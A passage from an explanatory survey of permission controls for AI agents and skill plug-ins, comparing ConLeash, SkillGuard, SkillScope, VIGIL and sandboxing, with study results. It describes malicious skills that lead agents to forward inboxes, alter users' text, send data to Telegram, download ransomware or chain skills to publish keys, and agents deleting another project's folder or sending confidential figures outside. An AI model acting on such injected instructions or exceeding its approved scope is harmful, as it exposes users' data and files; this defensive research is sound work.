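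These percentages are for single calls, and one wrong decision can spoil a long task. ConLeash got every decision right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server, but in 82.6% of those that used several. Many of the errors came from the language model that assigns the labels. It sometimes labelled similar calls differently, which led to unnecessary questions. The labels are compared by an ordinary program, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

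A more basic weakness is that the researchers produced the correct answers used for scoring by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The high scores show that the program applies its definition of a boundary consistently, but they don't show whether users would draw the boundary in the same place.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. They identified 291 boundary crossings among 1,435 tool calls, and ConLeash found 278 of them. Tool-wide "always allow" found none. Claude Code's auto mode found six, but it is designed to detect dangerous actions, not to track what the user approved. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only the first project.

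That deletion warranted a question, but the researchers don't say how many of the other 290 crossings the developers would have refused. The 278 crossings that ConLeash found amount to five or six questions per session. If the developers would have allowed nearly all of the crossings, those questions would add to approval fatigue and prevent little harm.

ConLeash is also slow at present. The researchers emphasise that comparing the labels takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the model takes 4.69 seconds to assign them for each call. This would add more than two minutes to a session with 29 calls, about the average among the 50. The researchers expect that preparing and storing labels in advance would remove most of the delay.

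### What 16 people chose

In a user study, 16 people each worked through three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow. In one task, the agent emails a project update to colleagues as requested and then sends confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, where it was scoped, and in 13.3% with the usual prompts, where it covered the whole tool. The scoped permissions allowed 41.9% of tool calls under ConLeash to run without prompting the user. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

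More lasting approvals would be a bad sign if they covered the whole tool, but a scoped approval still lets the user refuse when the agent tries to go beyond that scope. The study doesn't report how often participants refused, or how wide a scope they usually chose. It therefore shows that people are willing to use scoped permissions, but not that doing so stopped more harmful actions.

The ratio may also be higher than it would be in daily use. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they sometimes chose "always allow" just to make prompts stop, but they rarely did so in the sessions, where a researcher watched over a video call.

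Participants also wrote 48 fixed rules for a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it. A person would have understood that rule well enough, so users may have to learn which phrasings the program can handle.

### Rules written before the agent starts

ConLeash asks for a rule when a particular file or recipient is already on the screen. In the simulated-day experiment that Yan ran in August 2026, one group instead set its "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for four broad categories before the day began. Its results compare with those of the other two groups as follows:

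| | Prompt for every action | Model allows some, user decides the rest | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with its own rules had the weakest protection. Its gap with the group that answered every prompt remained statistically significant after correction, but its gap with the model-assisted group (14.5 percentage points after adjustment) did not. After random assignment ended, Yan recruited more people for the rules group only. Without them, the gap with the every-prompt group was slightly larger, at 25 points, but the rules group had only 16 people.

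People often chose "ask", which explains why the rules did little, but not why people then approved so many more excessive actions than the other groups did. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people chose "never" and no longer saw prompts for those actions. But even with every "never" counted as a refusal, about 60% of excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any action they were still asked about was acceptable. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

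The "never" rules did hold, stopping 31 excessive actions, but they also stopped 11 that the user's own tasks required, because each rule covered a whole category of actions. No task that day required private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required action. The 35 people couldn't know this when they chose their rules, and only 10 chose "never" for private information.

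These results count against broad rules more than against rules in general. Yan suggests narrower rules, limited by recipient, amount or type of data, which an agent could offer after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person. ConLeash offers a similar rule after a single approval. Its participants made lasting choices in almost half their decisions, whereas only 26 of the 140 rules in Yan's experiment settled anything in advance. The two groups differed considerably (13 of ConLeash's 16 participants used AI agents at least weekly, and Yan excluded people who work in software), and neither study compared the two kinds of rule directly. Still, it is plausible that people commit more easily to a rule about one folder than to one about all private information.

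### Limits that a path or recipient can't express

An agent can use only approved files and recipients and still do something the user has forbidden. In the invoice scenario from Hossain and colleagues, the auditor is an approved recipient, but the attachment contains raw invoice rows instead of totals. To detect this, a system has to record where the attachment's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does so, and when they let it block actions by itself, one test agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

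ConLeash's tainted label is a simpler record of the same kind, but it would handle this case less well. If the user marked the invoices as sensitive, the totals calculated from them would become tainted too, and a fixed rule against sending tainted data would block the summary meant for the auditor.

Other limits depend on facts about the target, such as who owns the files in Yang and colleagues' clean-up tasks. ConLeash has no label for ownership. Across the nine language models they tested as reviewers, stating the limits in the request cut the share of out-of-scope actions that got through from 58% to 9%. Adding results from earlier tool calls cut it to 2%, and then adding current details such as the owner cut it to 1%. A reviewer needs the limits to know whether ownership matters, and when the request didn't state them, the same extra information made almost no difference.

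ConLeash can't express limits in time either, such as "allow for today".

### Taking a permission back

Approvals in ConLeash widen as the user answers more questions, but Li, Khabra and colleagues don't describe how a user would narrow one again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, two of them only between sessions.

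Commercial agents did better, with some exceptions. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in early summer 2026, they found no way in the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without access, but when they reopened an old session, it still had access.

Scoped permissions can also overlap, which makes them hard to revoke. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system that turns a user's written instruction, such as letting the agent see the calendar for July, into a formal permission that the user can check. If the user allows October and separately allows the whole year, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the other one still includes that month. The system leaves it to the user to notice this. Permissions for files would behave the same way. Someone who withdrew access to the sales folder might forget that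 an earlier permission to search the whole home directory still covers it.

### What the server does after the check

ConLeash is not meant to stop attacks by malicious MCP servers. Li, Khabra and colleagues assume that a server may have faults or offer too much power, but that it does roughly what its description says. ConLeash checks the agent's request before passing it to the server. If a malicious server carried out a permitted search of the sales folder and also copied the folder to another computer, the request would still have the labels ⟨folder, context, untainted, {read}⟩, and ConLeash would let it through.

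The labels depend partly on what the server's author has written. Yan also built a program that sorts tools into categories based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation with ordinary, honest descriptions, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which would presumably cause more failures. ConLeash also reads the details of each call, but it still relies on the description to learn what the tool is supposed to do.

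For the same reason, ConLeash would not have solved the problem of Cherny's altered GIF skill, where a hidden helper function fetched the ransomware. If the agent had started the skill's script through an MCP tool, ConLeash could have asked the user whether to let the code run. Once the user agreed, there would have been no further tool call for ConLeash to check. ConLeash marks the output of any code it lets run as tainted, because it can't determine what the code did. That might have stopped the agent from emailing the finished GIF, but it would not have stopped the ransomware from encrypting the user's files.

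Claude Code's path rules have the same limit. Anthropic says they apply to the built-in file tools and to the shell commands Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens files itself. It tells users to turn on the sandbox to restrict such scripts.

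## Permissions declared and enforced for each plug-in

ConLeash limits an agent's calls regardless of which plug-in prompted them, whereas Android and Chrome enforce a separate list of permissions for each app or extension. Skills have a field that resembles such a list but works differently.

### What the allowed-tools field does

In Claude Code, the optional allowed-tools field in SKILL.md approves tools in advance. Anthropic's example skill for committing code lists three git commands there. Anthropic states that the field "does not restrict which tools are available", so a user who wants to stop a skill from using a tool must write a deny rule in the permission settings.

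*Beyond Maliciousness* describes the same behaviour, based on Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that the skill's instructions can outlast the pre-approval. In a later turn, Claude might still be following the commit instructions but would no longer have the skill's permission to commit.

A skill that comes with a project gets its pre-approved tool access as soon as the user trusts the project's folder. Anthropic advises reviewing such skills before trusting the folder, because "a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

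The field's name suggests that it limits which tools a skill can use, and Anthropic's guide once described it that way. A Chinese version of that guide, still in circulation in June 2026, recommends the field for read-only skills and security-sensitive work. Its example, "safe-file-reader", lists three tools for reading and searching. A skill written this way can now also edit files. In Manual mode the user would still see a prompt before an edit, but in auto mode most edits in the working folder run without one. The older guide also says that only Claude Code supports the field, which would mean that Anthropic's other products ignore it.

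### Why an unenforced list can mislead

Someone who reads "allowed-tools: Read" may reasonably conclude that the skill only reads files. *Beyond Maliciousness* compared such lists with what 6,309 skills from two marketplaces appeared able to do. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. The findings about what skills can do are estimates, because a language model inferred each skill's abilities from its files. The company that built the scanner also ran the study.

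| How the list compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Left out something the skill could do | 300 | 39% |
| Included something the skill did not need | 147 | 19% |
| Both errors | 157 | 20% |

The permission lists most often left out shell commands and network access, which a cautious reader would most want to know about. The permissions field cannot express access to passwords or keys.

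An author may leave out the shell so that users keep seeing prompts for it, since the field only skips prompts, so a missing entry isn't necessarily careless or dishonest. An unnecessary entry does more practical harm, because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. Using the same list to describe a skill and to skip prompts therefore works badly. Adding the missing tools would describe the skill better, but it would also remove their prompts, and leaving them out makes the skill look less powerful than it is.

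### Permissions written in a manifest

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate these purposes in *SkillGuard*. Their system adds a manifest to each skill, a structured file in which every entry names a capability such as reading files or posting data to the web. Each entry also states whether to allow the action, ask the user or refuse, and can set limits such as a folder. For the image converter, a manifest might contain:

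| Capability | Decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Allow | Working folder |
| Write files | Ask the user | Working folder |
| Run the skill's code | Ask the user | None |

There is no entry for the network, so the converter has no permission to use it.

To test whether their vocabulary was broad enough, the researchers read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace and noted every resource the instructions called for the agent to use. All but one of the 1,408 mentions fitted a category they had already defined. Skill authors could therefore probably describe most skills, but their descriptions would not necessarily be narrow, because "call an external service" covers both a company's own mail server and a stranger's.

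For the security tests, two researchers wrote the manifests after reading the harmless version of each skill, and could run a skill to see what it needed. The manifests averaged 7.4 permissions. Ordinary authors would probably take less care, and a malicious author would choose the permissions that limit their own attack.

### How SkillGuard checks a request

SkillGuard runs through the runtime's hooks, so it works without changes to the agent itself. A request goes through these steps:

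1. When a skill loads, SkillGuard adds the permissions in its manifest to a list for the session.
2. Before each tool call, it translates the call into a capability. Different agents have different names for the tool that writes a file, but all of them become "write files".
3. It looks for an entry that covers the capability and whose limits fit this call.
4. If the call runs a shell command, a separate language model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and works out what they would do. SkillGuard then checks those capabilities too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

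When an entry requires the user's approval, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". Suppose the converter tries to save its first picture and the user chooses "Allow this session". SkillGuard stores the approval together with the working-folder limit from the manifest. The converter can then save the next twenty pictures without a prompt, but the approval does not cover writing to the home directory.

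However, the stored approval covers everything the manifest allows. If the manifest had set no folder limit for writing files, "Allow this session" would cover writing to every file the agent can reach.

### What SkillGuard blocked

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on Skill-Inject, a benchmark that pairs ordinary skills with copies containing malicious instructions. In half of the attacks the instruction blended into the skill's normal work, and in the other half it was obvious. Each agent faced 50 of each kind:

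| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks by roughly half, but about one in five still succeeded. Codex gained the most protection, but it was also the only agent that completed less legitimate work with SkillGuard, which the researchers attributed to permissions missing from the manifests. Claude Code had little room to improve. It often refused suspicious instructions, but it also failed more of its ordinary tasks, and some attacks may have failed for the same reason those tasks did.

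No user took part. The test harness approved every request for a permission in the manifest, including those SkillGuard would normally ask the user about, so the results measure the manifests, not the prompts. Pan and colleagues call the results a lower bound because an attentive person might have refused some of the requests.

That holds only if SkillGuard blocks everything outside the manifest, as it did in the tests. Another passage describes SkillGuard asking the user about undeclared actions. In that version, a tired user could approve an attack that the tests counted as blocked. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a product's choice between the two versions matters a good deal.

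Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions the skill legitimately had. In one, the malicious instruction told an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding email requires the same network access as sending it. In another, a skill for Word documents replaced politically sensitive words in the user's text, which requires the same permissions as any other edit. Limits on addresses might have stopped the forwarding, but no list of permissions would have caught the changed words.

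### SkillScope and the user's current task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, compare a skill's actions with what the user has just asked for instead of with a fixed list. They describe a real skill called "deep-work" that tracks periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill also has the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and traces of the user's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it. For an action *a* and a request *p*, the test is:

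*a* exceeds the task exactly when *p* does not authorise *a*, or when the agent can complete *p* without *a*

SkillScope generates requests that should trigger a suspicious action and runs the skill twice for each, once as written and once with the action removed. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. A marketplace could do this before publishing a skill.

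Of 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, 100 exceeded their tasks. SkillScope detected 95 of these and wrongly flagged six others. Rewriting the 95 skills reduced the cases of excessive action by 88.6%, from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the excessive actions instead. In a survey of 68,312 public skills, SkillScope flagged 6,590, almost one in ten, as going beyond what some plausible request required.

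The new conditions are mostly sentences in SKILL.md, so they work only if the model follows them. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that the model sometimes overlooked a condition in a long file, which accounts for some of the 54 remaining cases. Written conditions are weaker than a runtime check because a malicious instruction might mislead the same model that has to apply them.

### VIGIL and the order of actions

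Some rules concern several actions together. A Databricks skill requires the agent to stop if a command-line program is missing or out of date. In one test run, the version check failed and the agent used the program anyway. Each command was permitted on its own, but running the second after the first had failed broke the rule.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, enforce rules of this kind. A language model translates a skill's written rules, and any that the agent's operator adds, into a formal language. The Databricks rule becomes:

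prec(run a Databricks command, successful version check)

Here prec(*x*, *y*) means that *x* may happen only after *y*. Other forms forbid an action outright or require a later step, and a rule can also require that two steps concern the same file. VIGIL records the agent's tool calls, and an ordinary logic solver checks each new call against that record, so the agent can't influence how a rule is interpreted.

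On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised eight false alarms in 80 harmless runs. A language model that read each whole run caught 48. Progent, which checks calls one at a time, caught 40 and raised 47 false alarms. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the attack, VIGIL and the language model performed almost equally well. VIGIL's advantage therefore seems to come from catching violations that span several steps.

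The researchers also ran published skills from companies including NVIDIA and Cloudflare. VIGIL raised alerts in 44 of 216 runs, and people confirmed 34 of them. The researchers had replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged the request, so none of these runs had live consequences. It is less certain how well VIGIL would interrupt an agent in daily use than how well it reads a record.

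VIGIL also depends on the rules it receives. It once blocked a harmless change to a single appointment because the translation of a rule about "bulk" calendar changes had dropped the word "bulk". A malicious plug-in author can leave out any rule that would get in the way, and then only the operator's rules apply.

The three systems check different things, and their scores come from different tests, so the numbers in this table don't rank them:

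| | SkillGuard | SkillScope | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for an action | The skill's manifest | The user's current request | Rules about sequences of actions |
| Who or what applies it | A program outside the agent | Mostly the agent's own model | A program outside the agent |
| Main result | Attack success fell from 35–37% to 18–21% | Excessive actions fell by 88.6% | 69 of 72 violations caught |
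| Typical miss | Misuse of a declared permission | A condition the model overlooks | Actions inside a script |

*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that none of these permission controls establishes that the skill is still the version someone approved. A runtime would also need an approval tied to a specific version.

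### What a sandbox adds

A rule about tool calls covers only the routes its designers thought of. Xia and colleagues examined two agent systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and found a way to use the shell that the rules for the file tools didn't cover. VIGIL missed a similar case, in which a script wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without any further tool call.

A sandbox applies its limits when a program tries to open a file or make a connection, regardless of which tool or script started the program. The limits hold even if the user approved the script by mistake or the model followed a false instruction, as long as neither the user nor the model can switch the sandbox off.

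Enforced permissions can interfere with plug-ins that need wide access. *Beyond Maliciousness* found signs of network use in 31% of skills, file writing in 31% and access to passwords or keys in 13%. A sandbox without a network would interfere with many of the skills that use one, and with some of the others during installation, because 2,871 of the 6,309 skills depend on outside packages. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) set out to test fixes for 55 weaknesses in public skills, but couldn't test two of the fixes because the sandbox prevented installation.

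A sandbox around the whole agent also has to satisfy its most demanding plug-in. If *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the actions that each plug-in needs, the sandbox must permit all of them together:

*S* ⊇ *D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ

A user who installs a web research skill alongside the image converter therefore has to allow network access, which the converter can then use too. Running each skill's scripts in a separate sandbox would prevent this for the scripts, but it would not separate the skills' written instructions, because the same model follows all of them.

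### Whether a sandbox is tight enough

Someone can judge a plug-in's sandbox by comparing it with the permissions the plug-in declares. The plug-in has no stated need for any access the sandbox allows beyond those permissions, and it can't do work that requires a declared permission the sandbox withholds.

Take the image converter again, in a sandbox that contains only the chosen photograph but leaves the network on:

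*D* = {read the chosen image, write the converted copy}

*S* = {read the chosen image, write the converted copy, send data over the network, download a program, start a program}

*S* − *D* = {send data over the network, download a program, start a program}

Turning off the network removes two of these three actions, and the converter still works because *D* − *S* is still empty. The converter could still start a program, but that program would have only the photograph to work on. For a skill that publishes pictures on a website, the same change would put "send data over the network" into *D* − *S*, and the skill would stop working. Without *D*, an administrator can see that a sandbox has network access but can't tell whether the skill needs it.

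### The GIF skill under these limits

A GIF maker works on local pictures, so it would have had no legitimate reason to declare network access in its manifest. If the manifest's limits had been enforced, Cherny's altered skill could not have downloaded its ransomware.

SkillGuard enforces the limit by having a model read the code before it runs. In a similar case, a skill for Word documents included a "backup" script that posted the document to an outside server, and SkillGuard blocked the script after finding that it needed the network. In the GIF skill, though, the download was in a helper function that Claude's own short program probably called, so the reviewing model would have had to follow that call to find the download. SkillScope might also have caught it, since the GIF comes out just as well without the download. VIGIL would probably have missed it because the download happened inside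 a script.

A sandbox without network access would have blocked the ransomware download even if no one had found the function. But if the attacker had packed the ransomware into the skill's folder instead, only the sandbox's limit on file access would have reduced the damage.

### Harm from permitted actions

Two skills can cause harm together even if each stays within its own permissions. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies access keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. A hostile web page could lead the agent to run the first skill and then the second, which would publish the keys without any change to either skill. Among 1,587 skills from popular repositories, the researchers found two combinations with this kind of weakness and confirmed both with test attacks.

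SkillGuard might make it easier for one skill to use another's permissions, because it keeps a single permission list per session and every loaded skill adds to it. For example, an email skill's network access could apparently also cover a request from the GIF skill. Pan and colleagues report no test with several skills loaded at once.

Authors may also request more permissions than they need. *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that this was the usual error on Android and in browser extensions, where the system enforced the declarations. Skill authors more often list too few, which the study attributes to the lack of enforcement. If runtimes began to enforce the lists, authors would have more reason to request too much, because users would complain when a missing permission made a task fail but would rarely complain about unneeded permissions. Cherny's altered skill could have requested network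 access "to download fonts", and many users would have found that plausible.

*Beyond Maliciousness* therefore proposes that a marketplace or independent assessor work out each skill's capabilities from its files and tie the result to the version examined. Nobody has tested whether such profiles would help users decide, and results from the study's scanner show how incomplete the profiles could be. The scanner inferred that half the skills could run shell commands, but detected only about one in twelve doing so in a trial run.
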